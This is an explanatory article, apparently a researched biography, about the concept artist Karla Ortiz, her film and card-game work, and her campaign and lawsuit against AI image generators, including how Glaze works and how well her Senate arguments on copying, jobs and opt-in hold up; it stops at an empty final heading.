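# Karla Ortiz: concept artist, illustrator and litigant against AI image generators

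## Who is Karla Ortiz, and what work made her name?

Karla Ortiz is a Puerto Rican concept artist, illustrator and oil painter who lives and works in San Francisco. She made her name in film and games, above all with her designs for Marvel's *Doctor Strange* (2016), and with fantasy pictures for books and the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. People outside those fields mostly know her as one of the most prominent critics of image generators, AI systems that make pictures from written descriptions. In 2022 she found that developers had trained these systems on her work without asking her. In January 2023 she and two other artists sued three of the companies behind the systems, and that July she testified before a US Senate subcommittee.

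### Concept art, illustration and painting

The official page for that hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2023), lists her as a concept artist, illustrator and fine artist. These jobs differ mainly in who the picture is for.

A concept artist designs characters, costumes and places before a studio makes a film or game, so that other people can build them. Ortiz explained the job using Chewbacca from *Star Wars* in *An Artist You Should Know*, an interview on the San Francisco culture site Broke-Ass Stuart from about the end of 2016. Someone first had to work out in drawings and paintings what Chewbacca looked like. Once the director had settled on a version, the pictures went to the teams who made the costume. The public mostly sees what the crew builds from concept art. Ortiz said that students often expect the public to recognise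 concept artists, and that she had taken a while to get over the lack of recognition and had come to think of herself and her colleagues as "secret agents".

An illustrator's picture is the finished work the public gets, printed on a card or a book cover, but unlike a gallery painting, it is made to a client's brief. Ortiz made this distinction in *Get to Know Karla Ortiz*, a 2018 interview with The People's Print Shop. She said she takes the same care over edges, brushstrokes and light in all her work, but her fine art is "in service to my own self", while her commercial job is to find visual solutions for clients.

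Ortiz explained how a commission works in her written answers to the subcommittee, *Questions from Senator Tillis for Karla Ortiz* (2023). The client describes what they want, and the artist sends sketches that try different directions. The client comments, and they revise until a sketch is good enough to be the basis for the final version, which the artist then polishes and delivers. She also described herself as a freelancer on hourly pay, so she is paid for the sketches and revisions too, and earns less from a production that needs less of that work.

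An image generator turns a written description into a finished picture without an artist. Developers train it on a very large number of captioned images. For Stable Diffusion, these came from LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion image web addresses with captions. The list doesn't contain the images themselves, so whoever trains a model has to download them. During training, software adds random noise to each picture and adjusts the model to get better at removing it, using the caption as a guide. The model gradually encodes which shapes, colours and textures tend to go with which words, which can include artists' names. When a user types a description, called a prompt, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until a picture matching the prompt remains. In *Written Testimony of Karla Ortiz*, Ortiz (2023) told senators more briefly that the model extracts a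 statistical survey of the captioned images and uses the correlations between text and image to answer the prompt.

### From Puerto Rico to Marvel

Ortiz grew up in Puerto Rico and, by her own account, started drawing when she was about three. As a child she drew the video games she played. At 12 she saw a *Magic: The Gathering* poster by the fantasy painter Brom, who later joined her lawsuit as a plaintiff. She told Broke-Ass Stuart that she became obsessed with illustration after she got into *Magic*.

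Little is documented about her formal training. In the same interview, she said she had crossed the country with a friend to attend a school in San Francisco, which she did not name. She had been in the city for about eight years at that point, which suggests she moved there around 2008. Her biography on *Karla Ortiz*, a page on the site of Schoolism, the online art school where she teaches, lists her employers but no school, degree or graduation date. The same is true of her biography at Spoke Art, a San Francisco gallery that shows her paintings.

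When Ortiz talks about those years, she mostly describes nearly giving up. She quit art for a month or two, depending on the account, and seriously considered becoming a physicist. She told Shoutout LA that she used to take a failed painting as proof that she lacked intelligence or skill, and that she recovered by treating pictures as puzzles she could solve with knowledge or practice. She names Iain McCaig, the concept artist who designed Darth Maul for *Star Wars*, as her mentor.

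She began in games. Spoke Art lists her employers, without dates, as Paragon Studios, a California studio owned by the Korean publisher NCSoft, then Ubisoft, Kabam, Industrial Light & Magic and Marvel. She must have worked at Paragon before NCSoft closed it in 2012, and the gallery's figure of "over 6 years" of experience, which also appears in the interview of about 2016, suggests she started around 2010. One published picture from her time at Kabam is a character for *The Godfather: Five Families*, an online game based on the films. Some art departments were uneasy about having a woman in the room. When a colleague said he hadn't known women painted mechs (giant robots), she told him she was composing hers out of cookware and kittens.

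Ortiz moved from games into film when she joined Industrial Light & Magic (ILM), the effects company that George Lucas founded for *Star Wars*. ILM says its concept artists visualise a filmmaker's ideas in the earliest stages of production. Ortiz has said that she was frightened when she joined because she was working beside her artistic heroes, and that she felt much the same on *Doctor Strange*, her first job with Marvel's film team.

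### How much of Doctor Strange is hers?

Interviewers and event organisers put Ortiz's design of Doctor Strange first among her credits, and they describe her role in strong terms. Ortiz told Shoutout LA that she "fully designed Doctor Strange". Playgrounds' *Karla Ortiz*, a biography for a 2024 event in Eindhoven, singles out "her design of Doctor Strange" as her most notable film work. In Schoolism's *Karla Ortiz Concept Artist Illustrator Interview*, the artist Bobby Chiu argues to her that she is the character's "de facto designer", which implies that the credit is not official. In her Senate statement, she called herself someone "who designed a loved superhero", without elaborating.

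Her published drawings suggest that she had a large role on *Doctor Strange*. Concept Art World's *Doctor Strange Concept Art by Karla Ortiz* reproduces fifteen of them, including Strange in casual clothes, at least two versions of his costume, a study of him in motion, a portrait, and a group of Zealots, the followers of the film's villain. More of her work is in the official art book. Wilding (2016), in *New DOCTOR STRANGE Concept Art Focuses On The Sorcerer Supreme In Training*, showed alternate costumes for Strange and for Mordo, his ally who turns against him. Ortiz said there that the challenge was to keep the feeling of the comics while making every piece of the costume work both alone and with the rest, which suggests that she was responsible for the whole figure. However, some of her published drawings are alternate designs that the film did not use.

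At least three other artists drew the same character. Ryan Meinerding, Marvel's head of visual development, posted an unused Strange design with gold embroidery across the shoulders of the cloak, MovieWeb reported. Andy Park, another Marvel concept artist, drew the cape more like a large overcoat, according to CinemaBlend's *What Doctor Strange's Costume Almost Looked Like*. *Astonishing DOCTOR STRANGE Concept Art Features Alternate The Ancient One and Mordo* (BaltazarOS, 2016) shows Ryan Lang's unused versions of Strange, Mordo and the villain Kaecilius.

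Meinerding's remarks in the art book help explain why it took so many. SlashFilm's *Doctor Strange's Signature Look Nearly Had A High-Fashion Modification For The Movie* quotes him counting the features that make Strange recognisable: grey in the hair, goatee, high red collar, amulet, chest symbol, blue tunic and scarred hands. Most characters his team had worked on had two or three. The team explored jackets, coats and fashionable menswear because a man in a cape would look odd on the streets of New York. The director, Scott Derrickson, recalled that the story then changed so that Strange was hardly ever out there in costume. The look moved back towards Steve Ditko's design for the original comics, so whoever drew the winning version was adapting a design about fifty years old.

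Costume designer Alexandra Byrne was responsible for turning the drawings into clothes. In SlashFilm's *Why Doctor Strange's Costume Was A Big Challenge To Adapt*, she describes many decisions that the drawings had not settled. The comic-book collar was so big that it would have hidden the actors' faces. She thought red and gold carried too many associations, so she kept the cloak nearly monochrome and added interest through details that show in close-up. For asymmetry, she gave one shoulder a semi-tailored cut, which she had never tried before. Her workshop made about six prototypes, and she had to commission 90 metres of wool from Japan without having seen it woven. She said that "you can draw a lot," but that the drape of the fabric determines how a cloak works.

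Neither Byrne in that interview nor Meinerding in the quoted remarks names the artist whose drawing the production adopted. Meinerding or Derrickson could settle most of the question by naming the artist. For now, it seems fair to credit Ortiz with a leading part in the concept design of Strange, and quite possibly with the drawing that the director approved. "Fully designed" can be true in her trade's sense, where the design is the picture that goes to the costume team, but it isn't true of the costume on screen, which also owes a good deal to Ditko, Byrne and the department Meinerding ran.

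### Other films and games

Lists of Ortiz's credits overlap but differ. In her Senate statement she named *Guardians of the Galaxy Vol. 3*, *Loki*, *Eternals*, *Black Panther*, *Avengers: Infinity War* and *Doctor Strange*, and said she had submitted art and designs for the video game *Final Fantasy XVI*. Schoolism's list shares only *Doctor Strange* and *Black Panther* with hers. It adds *Avengers: Endgame*, *Rogue One* and *Jurassic World*, and also names Universal Studios and HBO among her employers. Playgrounds omits *Endgame* but includes *Thor: Ragnarok* and "World of Warcraft", presumably the 2016 film *Warcraft*, since it appears in a list of films.

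The three lists look like different selections rather than contradictions. The film and television titles on the Senate list are all Marvel productions, and they are given as examples. Industrial Light & Magic did the effects for *Jurassic World*, *Warcraft* and *Rogue One*, so her work on them probably dates from her time there. Only *Doctor Strange* and *Black Panther* appear on all three lists.

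The amount of work behind a film credit can vary widely, and some of that work never reaches the screen in recognisable form. For *Black Panther*, Ortiz drew early designs for Shuri, the hero's 17-year-old sister, long before the studio cast Letitia Wright, according to her posts collected in SlashFilm's *Shuri Concept Art Showcases Early Designs For Black Panther's Sister*. She worked even more briefly on the sequel *Doctor Strange in the Multiverse of Madness* (2022). Meinerding asked her for a poster that could build excitement within the production and perhaps suggest new costumes, and she painted several versions of Strange on it. According to her account in ComingSoon (2022), one of them was an early inspiration for a costume that appears at the start of the film. Covid halted the production in 2020, and by the time it resumed she was working elsewhere.

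### Cards and books

Her first painting for *Magic: The Gathering* was "Teysa, Envoy of Ghosts". It led a short feature on her in Reactor, the science-fiction magazine then called Tor.com. The writer, who had met her years before as a "promising student", admired her subdued palette and a brushstroke that recalled the portraitist John Singer Sargent. The feature also showed "Mending Touch" and "Ashiok, Nightmare Weaver". The Casual Planeswalker's *Cards Illustrated by Karla Ortiz* lists nine cards, including "Ghoulcaller Gisa", "Famine" and a two-sided card of the necromancer Liliana, but it omits "Teysa" and "Mending Touch", so the total is at least eleven.

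Her paintings for books include a cover for Philippa Ballantine's *The Order of the Deacons*, the hardcover jacket of Evan Winter's *The Rage of Dragons*, and art for *The Sorcerer of the Wildeeps*, a short fantasy novel by Kai Ashante Wilson. She also illustrated stories that Tor.com published online, including Anna Tambour's "The Walking Stick Forest" in 2014. She was one of many artists who contributed to *The World of Ice & Fire* (2014), the illustrated history of the invented continent where George R. R. Martin set his novels. Concept Art World shows her illustrations of the warrior queen Nymeria, Prince Rhaegar Targaryen and King Viserys I from that book.

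Her awards come more from this side of her work than from film. She won Best Artist at the British Fantasy Awards in 2015, according to Locus' *2015 British Fantasy Awards Winners* (2015). Spectrum, a juried annual competition for fantastic art, gave her a silver award in its book category for *The Sorcerer of the Wildeeps*, according to Locus' *Spectrum 23 Awards Winners* (2016). A year later she won gold in the unpublished category for "The Death I Bring". Science Fiction Awards Database's *Karla Ortiz* lists the gold winner as "Orange Skies", but Muddy Colors' *Spectrum 24 Award Winners* (2017) shows that this was Jeffrey Alan Love's silver winner in the same category. The database also lists four nominations, including ones for "Ghoulcaller Gisa" and *The Rage of Dragons*, for the Chesley Awards, which a society of science-fiction and fantasy artists votes on.

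### Teaching and painting

Ortiz has taught alongside her studio work for much of her career. She travels abroad to give classes, and her Schoolism course, "The Live-Action Character", covers the kind of design she did for Marvel. Creative Bloq's *Karla Ortiz* lists a tutorial on painting bright daylight that she published in April 2015. She told Broke-Ass Stuart that great technique is the best route to success, financial or artistic, because art is like a language, and nobody can communicate in a language without knowing the words or how to construct a sentence.

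Her technique draws on nineteenth-century painting as much as on games. She works digitally and in oils, and says that each improves the other. She names Sargent, Anders Zorn, Jean-Léon Gérôme and the Pre-Raphaelites among her influences, and takes subjects from the Brothers Grimm and from Norse, Roman and Puerto Rican myth. In 2016 Spoke Art gave her a solo show, "Chimerical", of oil paintings on panel and graphite drawings on paper. Hi-Fructose's *The Absorbing, Mysterious Paintings of Karla Ortiz* described the work as brooding, with a sense of defiance throughout despite the varied costumes and periods. She has also exhibited at Thinkspace, Nucleus and Hashimoto Contemporary, and at Galerie Arludik in Paris.

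Far fewer people have seen Ortiz's personal pictures than have seen Doctor Strange, but a painter who works for herself ordinarily owns the copyright in what she makes, which matters for someone who goes to court over copying. Her *Doctor Strange* drawings on Concept Art World, by contrast, carry the line "All images © Marvel Studios". Owning the copyright also leaves her free to return to old ideas, as she did in 2018 with "Despierta", a print that began as a colour version of a drawing from many years earlier and ended up, she said, as a completely different picture.

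## How did she become an opponent of image generators?

Ortiz was at first curious about image generators. In April 2022 she came across a website called Weird and Wonderful AI Art, which showed machine-made "studies" under the names of artists, some of them close friends. The site was promoting Disco Diffusion, a free image generator that took some technical skill to use. She told the technology newsletter Disconnect that she thought it might be a university project, so she asked the artists about it. None of them had heard of the site, which also sold mugs and NFTs (digital collectibles) that looked much like the studies. The group asked the people running it to remove the names of artists who didn't want to take part, but got no answer.

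The published interview dates this to April 2020, which must be a slip, because her Senate statement gives 2022 and AFP's *Artist Karla Ortiz sees AI 'identity theft', not promise* (March 2023) reports that she discovered Disco Diffusion "about a year ago". She didn't make much of it at the time. Art theft was nothing new in her line of work, and she told AFP she had thought, "It's weird that this is happening, but whatever". All of these accounts date from after she sued, but they agree on the order of events.

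The training data alarmed Ortiz. Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E reached a wide public in August and September 2022, and she spent several afternoons looking up artists she knew in the data behind them and kept finding them. She has said that developers trained the models on almost all of her work, but she also made a narrower claim to senators, that LAION's data included almost all of her *fine art*, along with copyrighted work belonging to her clients. The narrower claim is easier to believe, since much of what a concept artist draws for a studio never goes online.

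By August she was also hearing that artists had lost jobs and students had lost internships. That winter the San Francisco Ballet advertised *The Nutcracker* with Midjourney pictures, and she thought the job could have gone to a photographer or an illustrator.

### What LAION-5B holds, and why a name works

Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025) reports that LAION, the non-profit that compiled LAION-5B, has said it only indexes links and stores no images. That is a fair description of the list, but it is little comfort to artists whose pictures developers then download. Ortiz calls this arrangement, in which a non-profit gathers the material and a company then builds a commercial product from it, "data laundering". She credits the term to the technologist Andy Baio.

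The captions usually come from the descriptions that web pages attach to images. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) explains that compilers of such datasets typically discard only entries whose text is very short or doesn't match the picture. They don't screen for copyright. Gallery and portfolio sites often put the artist's name in the description, so the name goes into the dataset with the painting. Shan and colleagues said in a conference talk that LAION-5B contained more than 50 paintings by Kelly McKernan, another of the three artists who first sued.

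The model treats a name like any other word in a caption, so typing "Greg Rutkowski" produces images that resemble the work of the Polish painter of dragons and battles. Ortiz told senators that her name affects the output only because developers trained the system partly on her work.

How well a model imitates an artist from their name depends on how much of their work it has seen. According to Shan and colleagues, the name alone can be enough for a well-known artist with a lot of art online, but it fails for others. A copyist can then fine-tune the model by training it a little further on the artist's pictures. In early 2023, 20 pictures and about 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card were enough, so blocking a name doesn't help much. Hill reported in a February 2023 *New York Times* story, *This tool could protect artists from AI-generated art that steals their style*, that Rutkowski's name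 stopped working in the version of Stable Diffusion released in November 2022. Users complained, and one pointed out that training a model on him "won't be too difficult".

Ortiz told senators that people had used Rutkowski's name as a prompt about 400,000 times by December 2022, across Midjourney, Stability AI's products and the pornography generator Unstable Diffusion. She called this a low estimate but gave no source, and there doesn't seem to be an independent count. Even if the number is right, it doesn't show how many people used his name or how many sales he lost, because one user can enter dozens of versions of the same prompt. Rutkowski gave more direct evidence of harm when he told Hill that he was getting far fewer requests for covers from first-time fantasy authors.

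### From a town hall to Washington

Ortiz took her findings to the Concept Art Association, a US non-profit for people in her trade, where she sits on the board, and to AI researchers, to check her understanding. She names Abhishek Gupta, who founded the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, as well as professors at the University of Chicago and researchers at the Distributed AI Research Institute, an independent group founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. By her account, all of them were shocked. They were interested in the ethics of AI or in defending people against it, so their reaction may not represent the field's, but it persuaded her that the artists weren't just "upset without knowing the details".

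The association held an online town hall hosted by Ortiz. She showed a chart of the main companies and their data, and introduced Rutkowski, who described searching for his own name and finding "fake works, signed by my name". She remembers the meeting as early September 2022. Chicago magazine places it four months before March 2023, which would make it November 2022. There may have been more than one meeting, since Shan and colleagues write of "town halls" and say that artists first contacted them in September.

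Kim Van Deun, a Belgian illustrator, had asked a University of Chicago laboratory whether Fawkes, its tool for hiding photographs from facial recognition, would also protect her art. It wouldn't, but she told the researchers about the town hall. Heather Zheng, who runs the laboratory with Ben Zhao, listened and found it shocking, she recalled in the University of Chicago's *Fighting Back Against AI Piracy*. Zhao was first in line to ask a question. He offered to help and suggested tracking how much of an artist's work had gone into a model, so that the artist could claim a share of the profit. Ortiz instead wanted a tool that would make image generators produce bananas whenever someone typed her name.

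The association then raised over $200,000 on GoFundMe to hire a lobbying firm, Hill reported. Ortiz said 5,000 people donated, and that the money was enough for a year's work in Washington. She credits the campaign with getting her to the Senate hearing in July 2023. The lawsuit was a separate effort brought by individual artists, though Shan and colleagues attribute it to the association.

Late in 2022 artists also protested against ArtStation, a portfolio site used by much of the industry, because it let users post generated pictures without labelling them. They flooded the site with anti-AI images for several weeks, until it banned those images. It isn't clear whether Ortiz helped organise the protest.

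In 2023 Ortiz spoke at a US Copyright Office listening session on AI and the visual arts. She later told senators that the staff were "wonderful and professional" but the panel was lopsided, with three artists on one side and two AI industry representatives and three lawyers on the other. She asked the office to invite more academics without AI industry funding and to let artists like her register large numbers of pictures for copyright at once, as photographers can.

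### How Glaze works

The Chicago researchers released Glaze, a free program, in March 2023. An artist runs a picture through it before posting, and it makes small changes that people barely notice. A model fine-tuned on enough of these pictures learns the wrong style, so someone who asks it for an image in Karla Ortiz's style should get one that doesn't look like her work.

The difficulty is that a picture's style is hard to separate from everything else in it. An image generator contains a component, called a feature extractor, that turns a picture into a list of numbers describing its objects, colours, layout and style together. Earlier cloaking tools pushed all of these numbers at once, and so wasted most of the change on things like the position of a tree. Glaze gets around this in three steps:

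1. It picks a target style that is clearly different from the artist's own, such as Van Gogh's.
2. It uses an image generator to repaint the picture in that style, keeping the content the same. The original and the repainted copy now differ mainly in style.
3. It adjusts the original, a little at a time, until the feature extractor gives it numbers close to those of the repainted copy.

Glaze looks for the change δ to a picture *x* that makes Φ(*x* + δ) as close as possible to Φ(Ω(*x*, *T*)), where Φ is the feature extractor and Ω(*x*, *T*) is the copy of the picture in target style *T*. It keeps the visible size of δ below a limit *p*. A higher limit gives stronger protection but makes the alteration more obvious. The calculation took about seven minutes per picture on an ordinary processor.

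### How the researchers tested it, and what Ortiz did

Shan and colleagues tested Glaze by fine-tuning models on work by four living artists, who each supplied 26 to 34 unpublished pieces, and by 195 historical painters. They did this both with and without Glaze. Artists then looked at sets of four originals and four imitations and rated how well the protection had worked. More than 1,100 artists took part in the main survey, and 151 of them judged harder cases in a second one.

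| Test | Artists who rated the protection successful |
|---|---|
| No Glaze | about 5% |
| Glaze at the standard setting (*p* = 0.05) | 93% |
| Only a quarter of the copyist's training pictures Glazed | 87% |
| Copyist tries to remove or get around Glaze | over 85% |

About 92% of artists were willing to post pictures altered at the standard setting. About a third would have accepted a setting four times as strong, which makes the changes obvious.

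These numbers are high, but there are two reasons to discount them somewhat. Raters counted an imitation that looked bad as a success for Glaze, which is reasonable for an artist worried about competition but isn't the same as hiding a style. The artists working with the laboratory had also spread the survey through their own professional groups, including the Concept Art Association, so many raters presumably wanted the tool to work. Still, they didn't approve everything, or the figure without Glaze would have been much higher than 5%.

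Ortiz told senators that she had worked alongside the researchers to develop Glaze. Shawn Shan, a doctoral student, coded the algorithm, and Ortiz isn't one of the paper's six authors. But the paper singles her out among the artists who helped, and the conference slides list her first. The artists advised on how much alteration their colleagues would tolerate and recruited people for the survey. Chicago magazine reports that Ortiz also gave the team her entire catalogue for testing.

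Her oil painting "Musa Victoriosa", which shows a woman surrounded by eagles and brandishing a laurel wreath, was the first artwork released publicly under Glaze's protection. "We're taking our consent back," she told Hill shortly before the release. By June 2023 people had downloaded Glaze more than 740,000 times. Two years later the total was over 8.8 million, including downloads of Nightshade, a second Chicago tool meant to damage models that train on treated pictures, according to *Light in the darkness* (Paradowski, 2025).

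### How long does the protection last?

Evidence since 2024 suggests that Glaze does not reliably protect artists from AI imitation. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools on ten artists and found that ordinary image-processing software could undo most of the protection. Online workers chose between imitations made from protected pictures and imitations made from unprotected ones. If protection made no difference, each kind would win half the time. With the best cleaning method, imitations from protected pictures won more than 40% of the comparisons for the typical artist. Artists might be harder to fool than the online workers, but not all of an artist's customers are artists.

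The Glaze team responded with version 2.1, which defends against those particular methods but can't help pictures already in circulation. Hönig and colleagues point out that the artist has to act first, and a copyist who has saved a protected picture can wait for a better way to remove the protection. The University of Cambridge (2025) announced one such method, LightShed, which its researchers developed with two other universities to detect and remove the changes made by both Glaze and Nightshade. It recognised Nightshade-treated pictures with 99.98% accuracy.

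Averages can also mislead an individual artist. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested six other protection methods on 300 artworks and found that the same treatment worked well on some and hardly at all on others. When every picture received the same treatment, 18% fell below the study's threshold for protection on one measure of style, but the figure was 48% among the quarter that were hardest to protect. Strong cleaning removed most of the protection.

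This is consistent with what the Chicago team promised. The Glaze Project warns users that the program "is not a permanent solution" and presents it as a stopgap until law and regulation catch up. Glaze probably still stops casual copyists who don't clean the pictures. Its makers also said from the start that it would help established artists least, because copyists can train on work that was online before Glaze existed. That limitation applies to Ortiz if almost all of her fine art was in LAION's data by 2022.

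### Since 2024

She told Disconnect that the campaign had become her "part-time job", though she would rather paint all day. In February 2024, onfocus' *How Artists Are Fighting Generative AI* linked to that interview. In July 2024, ABC News quoted her in connection with Glaze in *Artists are taking things into their own hands to protect their work*. She said that the whole question "boils down to consent" and that artists need a way to exist online.

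She also campaigns at artists' conventions. At LightBox Expo in October 2023, she spoke on one panel about Glaze with Zhao and on another about art and law with someone from the firm handling her lawsuit. A later LightBox Expo programme, undated but probably from 2025, lists her on "The Fight for Artists Against Generative AI" with Zhao, legislative advocate Deana Igelsrud and Matthew Butterick, a lawyer on her case. There is little sign of new interviews, talks or campaigns in 2026, but this is only weak evidence that she has stopped, because convention panels and meetings with congressional staff often leave little trace online.

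## What does she argue, and how well do her arguments hold up?

Ortiz objects to companies training generative AI on people's work "without consent, credit, or compensation". In her written statement for the Senate hearing of 12 July 2023, she said she was "not fundamentally opposed to Generative AI". She told senators that artists would accept models built from public domain works and then expanded through licensing.

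Payment alone wouldn't satisfy her. When a senator asked about negotiating a price, she said she personally wouldn't hand her work over to an AI, but that each artist should have the choice.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript shows that some of the other witnesses disagreed directly with her. Ben Brooks spoke for Stability AI, the maker of Stable Diffusion, which she was suing. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, defended most AI training as fair use, the legal defence that allows some copying without permission. Dana Rao, Adobe's general counsel, took a position between theirs and hers. The fifth witness, Jeffrey Harleston of Universal Music Group, mostly sided with her.

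### Do the models learn or copy?

Brooks compared a model to someone who visits an art gallery to learn to draw. Ortiz called this kind of comparison an "anthropomorphic trap". She wrote that artists look at other people's pictures to solve visual problems, but also bring technical knowledge and their own lives to the work. So, she argued, two people with the same training will paint the same object differently. In her view, a model "cannot create anything it has not already seen in its training data".

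Her claim is wrong if taken literally. During the hearing, Senator Thom Tillis generated a picture of a cat driving a 1960 Corvette with a surfboard in it, and the model didn't need that picture in its training data to make it. A more defensible version of her claim is that everything a model can do depends on pictures people made, and that it sometimes reproduces parts of them almost unchanged.

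She cited *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2022) for the second half of that claim. The researchers took 9,000 random captions from a set of 12 million images used to train Stable Diffusion and had version 1.4 of the model make a picture from each. They then used copy-detection software to find each picture's closest match among the 12 million. About 170 pictures, or 1.88%, scored above 0.5 for similarity, the level above which the researchers saw significant copying. They counted a picture as a copy if any object in it, including the background, appeared identically in a training image, apart from minor changes such as flipping, so some of the matches repeated only a background. None of the 9,000 pictures reproduced the image its caption came from.

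Ortiz told senators that models "frequently" produce identical or nearly identical output, which overstates a rate of 1.88%. She also quoted another artist's "napkin math" about the portrait app Lensa, which multiplied 25 million downloads by 50 images each and by 1.88% to get 23.5 million possible near-copies. The multiplication is right, but the rate doesn't apply to Lensa. It comes from images prompted with captions from the training data, and Somepalli and colleagues warn that these captions may trigger copying more often than other prompts do.

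There is also good reason to think 1.88% is too low. The researchers searched less than 0.6% of the training data (Ortiz's footnote says .06%, which is ten times too small) and missed copies of anything outside it. For example, the model reproduced Munch's *The Scream*, which was in the training data but not in the part they searched. They concluded that their results underestimate copying. Because the figure has errors in both directions, the study is good evidence that copying happens, but not of how often it happens in ordinary use.

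The risk of copying varies between pictures. Training images that the model copied closely appeared 34 times on average in the data the researchers checked, against about 12 times for a typical image. Ortiz's oil paintings presumably have far fewer duplicates online than *The Scream*, so a general-purpose model is less likely to reproduce one whole. Naming an artist raises the risk. When the researchers asked for paintings by title and artist, for about 20 artists, the model often reproduced known works with varying accuracy, and it kept the style even when it lost the content. Models that the researchers trained on only 300 faces also copied blatantly. The same might happen when people fine-tune a model on 20 of an artist's pictures, although fine-tuning isn't the same as training from scratch.

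Later research mostly makes the evidence on copying less clear-cut. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) treats copying as a matter of degree. According to *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026), earlier research found that partial copying is harder to detect and prevent than copying of a whole image. In *Finding DoRI* (2025), researchers took 500 prompts known to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce training images and applied methods that remove the parts of the model thought to hold those images. By adjusting the numerical form of each prompt, they could still get images back, which showed that the removal had blocked the usual way of producing the images without reliably erasing them.

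Nearly all of this concerns one model from 2022. *Finding DoRI* says that comparable studies of other models aren't currently possible, so nobody outside the companies can say whether newer generators copy more or less than that one. Researchers are still studying the problem, and *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (2026) appeared in October.

Brooks's statement that models do not store their training data was therefore too strong. Sag was more careful, writing in *Answers to Questions* that training data doesn't become part of a model "except in rare cases of overfitting", where the model fits particular examples too closely. He thought infringing output was extremely rare, and most likely with copyrighted characters. If he is right, a generated image of Doctor Strange would be more likely to give a claim to Marvel than to Ortiz.

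Sag also agreed with Ortiz that developers copy works when they assemble the training set, and that they need a legal excuse for it. He argued that they have one because a properly trained model takes abstractions from the pictures and doesn't pass their original expression on to the public. He accepted that this excuse fails if ordinary use of a model produces infringing pictures. On his own theory, then, how much current models copy matters far more than whether they learn like art students, and Ortiz has a stronger case if she argues about the models' copying.

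In her written answers, Ortiz also made the much broader argument that it is plausible that every output infringes, because a model can only "remix" expression from its training data. The replication study doesn't support this. More than 98% of the pictures had no match above the threshold, and a similar model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, showed no significant copying.

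### Does generative AI take artists' jobs?

Ortiz's best evidence about jobs is her own experience. In her July statement, she said that she had worked on three productions that used generative AI at different levels. In August she wrote that generative AI had "materially lessened my duties" on three productions and had already affected her income. She didn't name the productions or say how many hours she lost.

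The account is easy to believe, because a director who arrives with generated pictures may want fewer of the sketches and revisions that she bills for. Ortiz also passed on reports from colleagues that studios had asked famous veterans to paint over generated images for less pay, and that regular clients had disappeared. She acknowledged that there were no official studies yet. She feared that one visual director would end up correcting a machine's mistakes on a production that would once have employed dozens of artists.

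Brooks replied that smartphones didn't destroy photography and word processors didn't diminish literature. He expected people to keep valuing human art, perhaps at a premium. Sag's prediction was more useful. He thought the jobs most at risk were those whose product is easy to swap for another, such as stock photography, cover art and text written to attract search engines. Work seemed safer to him if it was made to order, part of a long relationship, or valued for its author's personality.

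Concept art falls partly on each side of that line. Studios commission it to order, which should protect it, but audiences rarely see it and don't know who drew it, so a studio gains little from being able to say a person drew it. Early sketches also need only be good enough to discuss. Brooks's premium seems much more likely to help Ortiz's gallery paintings than her film work. Sag lists cover art among the work in danger, which fits Greg Rutkowski's loss of cover requests.

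None of the witnesses gave figures for artists' hours or pay, so the hearing could not establish how large the losses were. Even a count of jobs could leave out much of the damage, because a freelancer can stay on a production and lose half her hours. Ortiz's testimony does show that the losses had reached a successful artist at major studios by mid-2023, when the main image generators had been widely available for less than a year.

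Her economy-wide number is much weaker. She cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI could diminish or eliminate 300 million full-time jobs, compared it with the roughly 333 million full-time jobs in the US and the EU, and concluded that AI threatened 89.9% of them. At the hearing, however, she described the 300 million as jobs "worldwide". If that is right, the percentage is meaningless because it divides a world total by the number of jobs in two regions. It also combines jobs that would disappear with jobs that would only change.

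She doubted that AI would create enough new jobs to replace those lost, noting that Google and Microsoft together employ only 356,000 people. But new jobs needn't be at technology companies. Sag noted that the jobs a technology destroys are easier to foresee than the ones it makes possible. He is right, but that is little help to illustrators who need an income in the meantime.

### Why not let artists opt out?

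Under an opt-out system, developers may use a picture unless its owner objects. Brooks said Stability AI had received opt-out requests covering more than 160 million images and was applying those requests to its next models. The makers of its dataset had also respected robots.txt, a file website owners can use to tell automated collectors to stay away.

One of Ortiz's two objections was technical. She argued that the only way to make a trained model forget a picture is to destroy the model and start again. Brooks largely confirmed this when Senator Alex Padilla pressed him. He said Stability AI retrains some models from scratch, but others are adjusted versions that may keep the same basic knowledge. The company also releases its models for anyone to download, so even a perfect replacement would leave the old ones in circulation. *Finding DoRI* also gives her some support, because it shows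 how hard it is to delete even a picture that researchers know the model has memorised.

She also objects that opting out puts the work on the wrong person. Artists would have to find their pictures among billions, repeat the search for every new model, and watch for copies that other people upload. Many don't know that their work is in a dataset and, as Harleston pointed out, can hardly withdraw it without knowing. Others don't speak the language of the opt-out form. Robots.txt doesn't help artists whose paintings are on a gallery's website, because the gallery controls the file.

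Rao proposed a "Do Not Train" tag that would stay attached to a picture wherever it was copied, and suggested that Congress could require websites and software to preserve it. The tag would remove much of the repeated form-filling, but it wouldn't help with pictures already used to train a model or old copies that have no tag.

The best argument against opt-in is about scale. Stability AI trained on about two billion images, and Brooks doubted that the technology would have been possible without fair use. Rao added that more data makes a model more accurate and less biased. Harleston replied that music services license millions of songs a week. Music is easier to license, though, because labels and publishers keep records of who owns what, which nobody does for most pictures on the web.

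Adobe had already shown that a company could build a popular generator without scraping the web. Rao said the company trained Firefly on its licensed stock photographs and needed extra engineering to get the quality it wanted from a smaller collection. Ortiz objected that Adobe had never asked its stock contributors to opt in to AI training and did not let them opt out. If she is right, Firefly shows that licensed training works technically, but not that artists will agree to it if asked.

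Ortiz's strongest argument is the one for opt-in. Most replies to it are about how inconvenient opt-in would be for developers, and they don't answer her point about who bears the burden. She goes too far in calling opt-in "the only way forward", since a lasting tag and a searchable list of training data would remove some of her objections. But developers would still control the default, which is most of what matters to someone who wants the right to say no.

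### Can an artist own a style or a name?

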